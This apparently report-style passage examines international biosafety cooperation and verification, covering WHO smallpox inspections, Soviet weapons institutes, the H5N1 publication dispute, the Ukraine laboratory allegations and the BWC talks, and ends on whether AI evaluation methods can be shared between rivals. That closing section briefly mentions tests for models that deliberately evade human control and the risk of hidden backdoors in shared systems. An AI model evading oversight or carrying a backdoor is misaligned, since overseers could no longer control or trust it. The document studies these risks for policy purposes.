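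| 3 | Can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work in a cabinet, sometimes with respirators |
| 4 | High risk of airborne, life-threatening disease without vaccine or treatment | Airtight laboratory and filtered exhaust, sometimes full-body suits |

Fixed biosafety levels are easy to teach and check. But people often chose a level by looking up the pathogen, and the same virus can be much more dangerous in one procedure than in another. The third edition of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* introduced a framework for risk assessment, and the fourth edition, published in 2020, bases its advice on that framework. The fourth edition defines risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm combined with the severity of that harm.

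*Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from ABSA, a professional association for biosafety specialists, explains the fourth edition's three tiers of protection. Every laboratory must meet the core requirements, and adds heightened control measures or maximum containment if its risk assessment calls for them.

Coronavirus testing is a good everyday example. WHO points out that rapid tests, PCR tests and virus isolation take place under very different conditions, although all three involve the same virus. A hospital that wanted to offer all three might apply the manual's five steps as follows:

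1. **Gather information.** The staff note how the virus spreads, how many swabs arrive each day and what they will do with each one.
2. **Evaluate the risks.** A rapid test needs only a few drops of fluid from the swab. PCR involves more handling, but a chemical can inactivate the virus early on. To isolate the virus, staff grow it in cells, which can produce far more of it than the swab contained.
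3. **Develop a strategy.** The hospital decides how much risk it will accept and whether it could avoid some of the work, perhaps by sending samples elsewhere.
4. **Select and implement measures.** Trained staff with gloves and good ventilation can do the rapid test in a clinic. For PCR, the laboratory meets the core requirements and opens the tubes in a cabinet. It grows the virus only with heightened measures, such as controlled airflow.
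5. **Review.** The staff repeat the assessment after an accident, or when a new variant or vaccine changes the risk.

A hospital in a poor country can therefore offer a simple test without paying for a building designed for virus cultures. Anyone can learn the method from the manual and does not need to contact a foreign laboratory. The manual's annexes contain blank forms and four completed assessments, so readers can study examples without seeing a real institute's plans.

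Checking a real assessment requires more openness. A laboratory that says it works at level 3 reveals little about its experiments. A risk assessment makes protection fit the work better, but it may list the microbe, the quantity and whether a procedure creates a fine mist. A foreign adviser has to read all this to check the assessment.

### WHO inspections of the smallpox laboratories

The closest biological equivalent to letting a rival examine a sensitive site involves smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may keep variola, the virus that causes it: one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and one at Vector, a virology center near Novosibirsk that was once part of the Soviet weapons program.

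International teams inspected both places between October 1999 and February 2000, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). Since 2007 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of WHO's member states, has required each to be inspected every two years. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts do the inspections, usually after the laboratory has shut down for maintenance and decontaminated its rooms. The inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus.

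In May 2017, two representatives of Russia's Vector laboratory observed the inspection of the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta, one of the most sensitive in the United States (WHO, 2018). They could not attend the inspectors' closed discussions or their presentation of the results to the CDC. WHO wanted the two laboratories to learn from each other and to see that it treated them equally.

The team organized its work around CWA 15793, a European agreement on managing biological risk in laboratories, but did not grade the CDC's compliance with it. The inspection covered 16 subjects, including training, transport and security. The inspectors graded problems by urgency. Priority 1 means an improvement is advisable, priority 2 means the laboratory must act in good time, and priority 3 means it must act immediately.

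The inspection took five days, including a full day in the facility. The inspectors read manuals, minutes and logbooks and studied floor plans. Only two of them could enter the long-term virus store. Because the laboratory was closed, they saw no practical work. Instead, they picked a past transfer of material and watched the security video of it. This was sensible and helped in part, but they could learn little about everyday habits from one recording.

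The inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction. Earlier inspectors had noticed that the connectors for the air hoses kept trapping gloves, and the CDC was now fitting a better design. Trainers still did not consistently sign training records, and some backup filters were not yet part of regular maintenance. The inspectors also wanted the CDC to review the evidence that its disinfection methods worked, because variola is more stable outside the body than viruses such as Ebola. Any high-containment laboratory could use most of this advice, and none of it explains how to make smallpox more dangerous.

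One finding shows a conflict between safety and secrecy. Air-fed suits are so noisy that staff wear earplugs, and the previous inspectors had suggested putting radios inside the suits. The CDC had not found a radio that met its security requirements, such as adequate encryption.

WHO publishes the inspection reports, but only after removing scientific and security details. The 2017 report calls the electronic inventory a best practice without listing its contents. The security section says the inspectors checked several layers of access control and had no concerns, but it doesn't describe the locks or the guards. Readers can learn what kinds of safety problems the inspectors found, but they have to trust the inspectors' judgment on security.

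#### The latest inspections

WHO most recently visited Vector from November 3 to 8, 2025. Inspectors visited the CDC in Atlanta from April 27 to May 1, 2026, and WHO (2026) reports that they again found nothing requiring immediate correction. They asked the CDC for a plan to deal with the remaining issues.

Inspections have not always kept to schedule. WHO lists no inspection of Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, even though a gas cylinder exploded there in September 2019 and started a fire that injured a worker. According to the South China Morning Post, the Russian health agency said there was no threat of contamination. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay, since Atlanta also went three years without an inspection.

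The inspections have still outlasted nearly all American nuclear security work in Russia. It probably helps that the inspectors represent WHO rather than the US government, and that both countries accept the same inspections. Both laboratories also want to keep their virus stocks, which many countries once wanted destroyed, and refusing inspectors would make keeping them harder to defend. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

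Some contact continues between visits. When a long-term freezer failed in April 2021, staff moved the samples to another one until August. WHO received written notice of the move, according to a committee report reproduced in *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*.

Inspectors examine only the places that governments have declared, so years of visits to Atlanta and Novosibirsk could not have uncovered the smallpox vials kept on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. A Food and Drug Administration researcher found the decades-old vials in a storage unit there in 2014. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reports that nobody had full responsibility for the room and its contents.

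### Former Soviet weapons institutes

Vector's contacts with American specialists began with a broader effort to find peaceful work for Soviet weapon scientists. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. When GAO auditors visited six former biological weapons institutes in December 1999, many senior scientists told them they earned $40 to $80 a month. American officials feared that Iran or a terrorist group would offer more.

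The ISTC paid its grants directly into the scientists' bank accounts so that their institutes could not divert the money. Two early projects at Vector developed vaccines against hepatitis A and measles, and Russia was producing both within two years. In 1997 the United States and Russia began eight pilot projects at Vector and at Obolensk, a center for bacterial research near Moscow. The National Research Council's *Ensuring Appropriate Use of Biological Assets* (2013) describes seven of them as successful and says they showed that Americans could work inside institutes that had been closed to them.

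Most of the ISTC's biological work was research rather than biosafety. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* counts 702 projects in the life sciences, worth $234 million. Fourteen projects, worth nearly $18 million, improved physical security and biosafety at institutes with dangerous collections. At Vector and Obolensk, the first stage was to include fences, sensors, cameras, safer laboratories and guard training. The second was to set up a system to account for the pathogens.

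This accounting cannot work like accounting for plutonium, because microbes multiply. A thief can take a tiny sample and grow more, while the original stock seems untouched. GAO noted that someone could carry dried anthrax spores out of a building in a sealed, thumbnail-sized vial that an X-ray machine would not detect. An institute therefore depends more on controlling who can open the freezer.

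American and Russian specialists shared their experience of designing, installing and running biosafety equipment. Vector kept the equipment working for many years, according to the National Academies' *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology Vector*, although that account comes partly from Vector itself. Some Russian nuclear sites had a worse record. Foreign money made up more than a quarter of Vector's budget in 2002, so the center had good reason to maintain equipment that foreign partners cared about.

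American officials acknowledged that their help could preserve skills and buildings that Russia might use for weapons. They required each institute to promise not to do offensive research, reviewed every project in advance and audited the spending. For the most sensitive work, they wanted an American scientist in the laboratory. These safeguards could not stop a Russian scientist from later using the same skills at a military institute that was closed to Americans. The officials still thought that leaving the institutes without help was more dangerous.

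In return, the United States gained some access to more than 30 of about 50 nonmilitary institutes. In January 2000 the Pentagon told Congress it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not then doing offensive work. Joint projects gave Americans a reason to visit regularly and talk to the staff, which a published manual could not do. But the visits mostly covered buildings and people involved in American projects, so they provided weaker evidence than an inspection of the whole site.

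By 2004 foreign support for Vector was falling. The Russian ministries had changed their policies, and Washington insisted that Vector's scientists refuse money from certain foreign organizations. Joint smallpox research with the CDC ended in 2007. The State Department's annual spending on biosecurity in Russia fell from about $20 million in 2006 to less than $1 million for new projects in 2012. Russia later left the ISTC, which moved to Kazakhstan. Its remaining members renewed the agreement in 2015 and made its mission global, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheet*.

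### Training for the Wuhan laboratory

France went beyond advice on biosafety and helped China build a laboratory at the highest containment level, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. President Jacques Chirac approved the project in 2004, the year after the SARS epidemic. Mediapart describes the laboratory as a replica of one in Lyon run by the French medical research agency Inserm. Critics in France had doubted that the Chinese health authorities would adopt international safety standards. The Mérieux Foundation, which had built the Lyon laboratory, supervised what Le Quotidien du Médecin called an extremely sensitive transfer of technology.

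Before their laboratory opened, four of the Wuhan staff also trained in Lyon and two at the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas. The staff describe this in an article about their training program, and *Cosa vogliono farci credere stavolta* (2021), an Italian blog post, reproduces part of the article. In February 2017 the French prime minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, attended the laboratory's inauguration ceremony in Wuhan. Muller (2017) interviewed the director of the Lyon laboratory about the project in *Hervé Raoul : « Le laboratoire P4 de Wuhan, une réussite? »*.

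France had planned a longer partnership. It budgeted 1 million euros a year for five years, enough for about 50 French scientists to help train their Chinese colleagues. The newspaper Le Figaro later reported that these scientists never left for Wuhan and that France gradually lost the supervisory role it had expected. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, repeated this report and also cited a January 2018 State Department cable warning that the laboratory lacked highly trained technicians.

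Yuan Zhiming, who led the laboratory's construction, said in July 2021 that it had not had a leak or a human infection since it began operating in 2018, ThePrint reported. Yuan had an obvious interest in saying so, and foreign experts do not regularly inspect the laboratory as they do Vector. But the cable does not contradict him, because a new laboratory may be short of technicians without having an accident, and this one may have trained more of them afterward.

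The quality of French training for the institute's most secure laboratory cannot settle the origin of COVID-19, because the institute did much of its coronavirus research at lower containment levels. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that France transferred the building but did not establish the long working partnership it had planned. A few visitors could bring written procedures home from Lyon, but fifty French scientists working in Wuhan could also have corrected mistakes as they happened and given France more knowledge of how the laboratory operated.

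### The Tianjin guidelines

Since the pandemic, Chinese and American specialists have found it easier to agree on principles than to work in each other's laboratories. The Tianjin Biosafety Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists appeared in July 2021. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed them from an earlier proposal by China and Pakistan under the Biological Weapons Convention.

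The guidelines contain ten principles that institutions can adapt for their own codes. For instance, scientists should weigh the risks of their research beforehand and think about possible misuse when they publish. Institutions should train their staff and give them a way to raise concerns.

A government can endorse these principles without revealing an experiment or admitting an inspector. That made agreement possible while the United States and China were arguing about the origin of the pandemic, but it also means outsiders cannot tell from an endorsement whether a laboratory has changed anything. A junior scientist could still cite the guidelines when questioning a risky experiment.

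### Whether shared practice reduces accidents

It is fairly certain that the individual measures work, because engineers can test how many particles pass through a filter and whether air flows into a room. The inspections in Atlanta also showed that outside advice can remove a known hazard, such as a connector that traps gloves. It is much harder to show that a laboratory has fewer accidents because it received foreign training or adopted an international manual.

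To compare accidents fairly, researchers need to know how much dangerous work people did:

accident rate = number of accidents / hours of work

Suppose one country records four infections in 2 million hours of laboratory work and another records two in 500,000 hours. The second country has fewer infections but twice the rate, at four per million hours instead of two. Most countries do not publish both infection counts and hours worked, and no complete worldwide register of laboratory accidents exists.

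Better practice can even make a laboratory's safety record look worse, because trainers encourage staff to report torn gloves and near misses that they might once have kept to themselves. If reports double after a training course, the laboratory may have become more dangerous, or staff may just be reporting more of what goes wrong. Serious infections are harder to hide, but they are rare enough that a laboratory could go years without one through luck.

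The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, issued 164 final inspection reports and two observations requiring immediate action in 2025, according to its *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary*. These figures give some indication of what inspectors found, but they are not accident rates.

Written rules are also a poor substitute for evidence of what laboratories do. GAO compared the public documents of ten other G20 members with American guidance on ten subjects. China's were comparable on seven, including training and the transport of materials, and somewhat comparable on the other three: biosecurity programs, emergency response and institutional policies. GAO did not examine whether anyone enforced the rules. It found no comparable documents from Japan on any of the ten subjects, but this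 does not show that Japanese laboratories are less safe than Chinese ones.

Even in the United States, laboratory practice can fall far short of the guidance. In June 2014 the CDC reported that some of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In May 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that one of its laboratories had shipped live anthrax to others. ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?* links these cases to a 2016 GAO report that called for more up-to-date policies and stronger oversight. Lack of access to good advice was not the main problem, since American laboratories had helped write much of the world's biosafety advice.

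A better test would compare accidents per hour worked at laboratories that had received outside training and at similar ones that had not yet received it, using the same definition of an accident. Governments may hesitate to provide the data, because an accident report can reveal a weakness, just as a report of a broken alarm at a plutonium store can. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures and publishes yearly totals, which is more than most governments do. Those figures still cannot isolate the effect of international help, because Canadian laboratories have shared methods with foreign ones for decades.

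## Biological cases where safety and weapons knowledge could not be kept apart

Laboratories can share containment methods without discussing their experiments. Safety knowledge is much harder to separate from weapons knowledge when health officials need to know exactly what makes a virus dangerous, or when inspectors have to find out what a laboratory is for. The separation can also fail for political reasons, if a rival government calls a public health laboratory a weapons plant.

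### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That fall the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Both described mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Until then it had been uncertain whether H5N1 could adapt in this way, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

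Health officials needed to know that such a pandemic was possible, but the board feared that the papers would help someone cause one. In December 2011 it advised the journals to publish the general result and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the board was worried about an accidental release as well as terrorism.

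American officials could share just the idea of coded weapon locks with the Soviet Union, because Soviet engineers could design their own. But a laboratory checking samples from sick birds for dangerous mutations needs to know which mutations the researchers found. The details most useful for surveillance were therefore among those the board wanted to remove. The same problem can arise with test questions about dangerous AI abilities.

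One possible compromise was to give the full papers only to people who needed them. The board wanted such a system, but none existed, and it expected that setting one up would raise complex questions, many of them legal. Bird flu crosses borders, so the readers would have included health ministries, laboratories and vaccine makers in many countries. Somebody would have had to decide who got access and keep those people from passing the details on. Flu researchers, unlike nuclear weapon designers, do not work for a few employers that can require security clearances.

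In February 2012, WHO held a technical meeting on the two studies, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data. Both later revised their papers. The board met again in private on March 29 and 30 and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision.

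The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make the virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the data to improve surveillance and the choice of vaccine strains. They worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

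The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately, because the altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

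Kawaoka believed the board had changed its mind because it now understood the work's value for public health, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The dissenters' doubts about surveillance were reasonable, but the members' disagreement about the virus itself is more revealing. All eighteen had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, yet they could not agree on whether the virus it described was both lethal and airborne. A list of presumed secrets, like the one American nuclear reviewers use, is much less useful if experts cannot agree on what a finding would let someone do.

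Both sides agreed that governments should look for such problems early in a project. Once the experiment is over, reviewers can only choose whether to release or withhold information that may save lives but may also lead to deaths.

### Why peaceful and weapons work look alike

The board at least knew what the two laboratories had done. Inspectors in a foreign laboratory may have to work that out themselves, with few clear biological signs to guide them.

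Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium usually requires a reactor or an enrichment plant, but a biological weapons program can use the same equipment as an ordinary drug company. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and it fits inside a normal factory building.

Quantities are a poor guide too, because living agents multiply:

number after t hours = starting number × 2^(t / doubling time)

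If a microbe doubles every hour (an invented figure), its numbers grow about a million-fold in 20 hours. An inspector who measures a laboratory's stock therefore learns little about how much it could have a week later. And if the stock is destroyed, anyone who kept a sample can easily regrow it.

The law also depends on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. According to a 2023 article from the Indian defense institute IDSA, this intent-based definition has kept the ban up to date because it covers microbes that nobody could have made in 1972. The drawback is that the same vial can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar definition but adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities, so inspectors know what to check.

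Biological inspectors have to judge whether a laboratory's equipment, staff and records fit its stated purpose, because no instrument can measure intent in the way that an information barrier can check for plutonium. To do that, they need to look around and talk to people, which may expose the commercial or military secrets the host wants to protect.

### The 1992 agreement on visits to biological sites

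The United States, Britain and Russia tried such inspections in the early 1990s. The fullest account is a chapter in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the visits.

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed research at a secret Soviet biological weapons institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's information, and Gorbachev invited their experts to visit. The three governments negotiated the terms for so long that the Soviet authorities had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

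In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes of Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet weapons program. At Obolensk their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considered a pretext. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Soviet experts visited four American sites that December. They saw derelict equipment from the program the United States had ended in 1969 and claimed the Americans were keeping it in reserve.

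In September 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the three governments made a formal agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research and would accept visits to any nonmilitary biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The governments left the terms for military sites to a working group.

The first test was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in November 1992. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russians concluded that nothing improper was going on, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

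British and American teams then visited four Russian sites, from October 5 to 16, 1993, and from January 10 to 21, 1994, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British parliament. The official notice period was 24 hours. At several sites, the teams and their hosts argued about where the site ended, because suspicious neighboring buildings belonged to other organizations. The Russians would open those buildings only if the visitors gave up one of the four sites they were entitled to see.

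At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams found evidence of a weapons program that had continued after the treaty took effect in 1975. They saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne agents, stricter containment than the current work needed and space for weapons-filling lines. Each item might have had an innocent explanation, and Kelly acknowledges that the visits produced no "smoking gun". The teams could judge what they saw only because Pasechnik and a second defector, Ken Alibek, had told them what to expect. Alibek had escorted visitors for the Soviet side on the earlier visits and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived them.

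#### Why the visits stopped

Russia insisted on visits in return. In February 1994 its experts visited two American sites of the drug company Pfizer and a government animal disease laboratory, and in March they visited Evans Medical in Liverpool. Pfizer worried about its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Evans Medical, with help from government advisers, had no difficulty showing the Russians what they asked to see.

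The visits used managed access, which lets a host protect sensitive rooms, equipment or documents as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' questions in other ways. The same rule can hide a drug company's valuable production strain or a weapons institute's weapon. Pfizer's reaction shows that reluctance to admit inspectors is weak evidence of guilt. But a host that hides a great deal gives the inspectors more reason for suspicion.

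Military laboratories have legitimate secrets. Researchers who develop vaccines and detectors for soldiers know which agents the soldiers cannot yet detect or survive, and an enemy would want that information. Russia also had illegitimate secrets to protect, because its military institutes had been at the center of the illegal program. Kelly thought Biopreparat was only on the edge of it. An inspector who was refused entry could not have told which kind of secret Russia was protecting.

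The United States, Britain and Russia held talks in London and Moscow in 1994 about visits to military sites but never agreed on access. New rules limited visits to two days and required both sides to agree on each visit's purpose beforehand. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their past programs. Russia's account, which followed in October, fell well short of what they had expected. Western leaders also had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. The last document in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered.

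The visits did confirm much of what Pasechnik had said, and Kelly credits the wider process with encouraging President Boris Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. But the visits could not establish whether Russia had stopped breaking it.

### American-supported laboratories in Ukraine

The United States spent years helping former Soviet republics secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. The legal basis for this work in Ukraine was a 2005 agreement between the US Defense Department and the Ukrainian health ministry. Its stated subject is preventing the spread of technology, pathogens and expertise that could be used to develop biological weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry cited the same agreement as grounds for suspicion in *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022).

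*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia made low-level accusations about these laboratories for a decade, then escalated them after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia presented documents that it said came from captured laboratories. The Intercept (2022) found that some of them concerned work with a German tropical medicine institute on detecting diseases such as dengue fever. Another was a proposal to test for infections and sequence genomes, but the CDC said the project was never funded and never began.

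In June 2022 Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under the treaty, only the second in the treaty's history according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Cuba had requested the first in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading insects to attack its crops. The countries met privately in Geneva from September 5 to 9. Russia raised an American patent, the microbe collections in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 liters of aerosol, and the Pentagon's funding.

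The United States and Ukraine answered with presentations and written statements. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records no consensus on the outcome. The biosecurity researcher Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, sorted the 90 participating countries by their published positions:

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had broken the treaty | 1 (Russia) |
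| Denied it as the accused | 2 |
| Supported Russia's use of the process or said that questions remained | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty process without taking a side | 12 |
| Published no position | 25 |

Russia then took its complaint to the UN Security Council, the first time any country had used that treaty procedure. It proposed a commission of the council's 15 members that would report by November 30. The council rejected the proposal on November 2, with two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions. Lentzos finds that 13 members considered the evidence inadequate, so the ten abstaining countries were not undecided about the accusation. A UN official had told the council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate one.

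The documents support the American and Ukrainian account of a public health and threat reduction program. Documents cannot show that a country has no secret weapons laboratory, but Russia, as the accuser, had the burden of supporting its claim. Britain and the United States had also accused Moscow of hiding weapons work behind civilian science, but they had testimony from senior defectors, and their experts found equipment on site that matched it.

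The American program was easy to misrepresent because the Pentagon paid for it and it worked with laboratories that kept dangerous microbes, since those were the ones that needed better security. Having a civilian health agency run it might have reduced suspicion, but would probably not have been enough, because Russia also presented the German institute's work as weapons research.

Better disease surveillance requires staff to collect, grow and identify pathogens, and a hostile government can describe each of those activities as preparation for an attack. Armed guards and concrete blocks at a plutonium store, by contrast, are hard to mistake for a bomb program. A country considering help with disease surveillance now has to weigh the risk of this accusation. Still, eight other countries, including Armenia, Georgia and Iraq, joined the United States and Ukraine in a public statement that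 the programs had benefited global health.

### The May 2025 order and foreign research

American officials, too, are suspicious of biological work abroad. On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The definition lists seven outcomes, including resistance to treatment and a change in which species an agent can infect. Experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's could easily fall under that definition.

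The order treats foreign research in three ways:

- **Dangerous gain-of-function research:** Agencies must stop funding it in "countries of concern", and in any other country without adequate oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) names China and Iran as examples of countries of concern.
- **Other life science:** Agencies must also stop funding other research in those places if they decide that it could reasonably threaten health, safety, the economy or national security.
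- **Grant terms:** Recipients of federal life science money must certify that they do not take part in or fund risky foreign research that breaks the order's rules. An institution that violates the terms may lose its current funding and up to five years of future grants.

At home, Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded research of this kind until officials wrote a new oversight policy, which was due within 120 days. A 2024 policy had been set to take effect the day after his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

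The order restricts research by its likely results and its location. Officials can refuse to fund an experiment before it produces a dangerous finding, which avoids the dilemma the advisory board faced in 2011. There is also a good case against funding risky experiments in laboratories that American officials cannot supervise.

The order does not ban explaining a ventilation system to a Chinese colleague. But its category of other life science is broad, and a university facing a five-year penalty may decide against even a harmless joint project. American scientists would then know less about how foreign laboratories work. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of the measures against misuse but warned that the order also threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats.

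### Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention

The convention has no international inspection system, though one could in principle settle some of these suspicions. Its members negotiated a binding inspection protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Kelly thought the drug industry's reaction to the Russian visits had contributed to the rejection.

Supporters of verification can cite the dispute over Ukraine. Twelve countries at the 2022 meeting backed the treaty without taking a side and argued that a verification procedure would have resolved the questions Russia said it had. Neutral inspectors could have examined the microbe collections and published their findings. Russia might have rejected those findings, but other governments would have had independent evidence in addition to the competing presentations.

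Kelly was much less hopeful about detecting a real violator, and he doubted that any procedure devised so far could show whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. Inspectors who visit only declared civilian sites may show that an accusation against those sites is false, yet miss a program at a military institute. Whether such a system is worthwhile depends partly on how much a government values being able to clear an innocent laboratory.

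The members returned to the subject in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. It covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advice and international assistance, and it has to report to a review conference in 2027. It works by consensus, so a single country can block the result.

Delegates to the BWC Working Group had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or informally, by the end of their session of August 17 to 21, 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group is further from a deal than that figure suggests, because the agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless the members adopt the whole report, and the remaining ones include some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, where some countries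 want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

Even if delegates agreed on the full draft, it would not create inspections, but would set up another group to continue discussing verification. A United Nations transcript from August records a compromise on what that group might cover: banned activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. Delegates had still not settled whether any arrangement could be legally binding, and the United States had raised questions about that wording. Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions.

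The dispute extended even to the Tianjin guidelines, voluntary principles that Chinese and American institutions had helped write. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. China, which had wanted the group to "endorse" the guidelines, said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without a deal.

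## Whether AI evaluation methods can be separated from AI capabilities

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities face much the same problem as the reviewers of the bird flu papers, because the details most useful to another tester may also help someone build the ability. The problem became more pressing after the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, when their governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control.

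### The argument from nuclear precedent

People who favor such sharing often cite permissive action links (PALs), the coded weapon locks that Americans described to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A "PAL for AI" would be a method that makes a rival's systems safer without making them more capable. RAND drew the comparison in January 2025. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, April 2025) also draws it, and *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites the same American disclosures.

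The argument has four premises:

1. Each country is better off if the other's AI is safer.
2. Experts can describe a safety method without revealing the capability it deals with.
3. Somebody can tell in advance which methods can be described in this way.
4. When experts from both countries work together, only the safe part passes between them.

There is a good case that each country gains from the other's safety. RAND mentions the dangers of biotechnology spreading, a faulty autonomous weapon setting off a crisis, and large accidents in economies that depend on AI. But it also warns that safety measures, which it likens to "seatbelts and brakes", could let Chinese organizations move faster with AI. If AI became more reliable, armed forces would use it in more systems, where it might still fail. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness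 if it had permissive action links (PALs).

This objection is weaker for evaluations than for brakes, because an evaluation can give a developer a reason to delay a release, for example by showing that the model could help with a biological attack. A reassuring result may instead encourage the developer to release the model, and if the test was poor, the developer will do so with false confidence.

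### The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues compared

Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong if rivals did AI safety research together. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about some other technology, or give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage. They judged four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
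|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI systems and hardware | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, for example during visits to data centers | Possible through a hidden backdoor |
| Protocols and best practices | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of subject | Little, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared computers and software | Possible, but perhaps only slightly | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possible | Possible through misuse or backdoors |
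| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, especially through elicitation | Depends on the subject | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols were the easier areas for cooperation. In verification, one party has already made a claim, and the other only confirms or refutes it. For example, a verifier would check a developer's statement about which data it used to train a model, whereas an evaluator might try to find out what the data were. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, such as a common definition of an AI incident.

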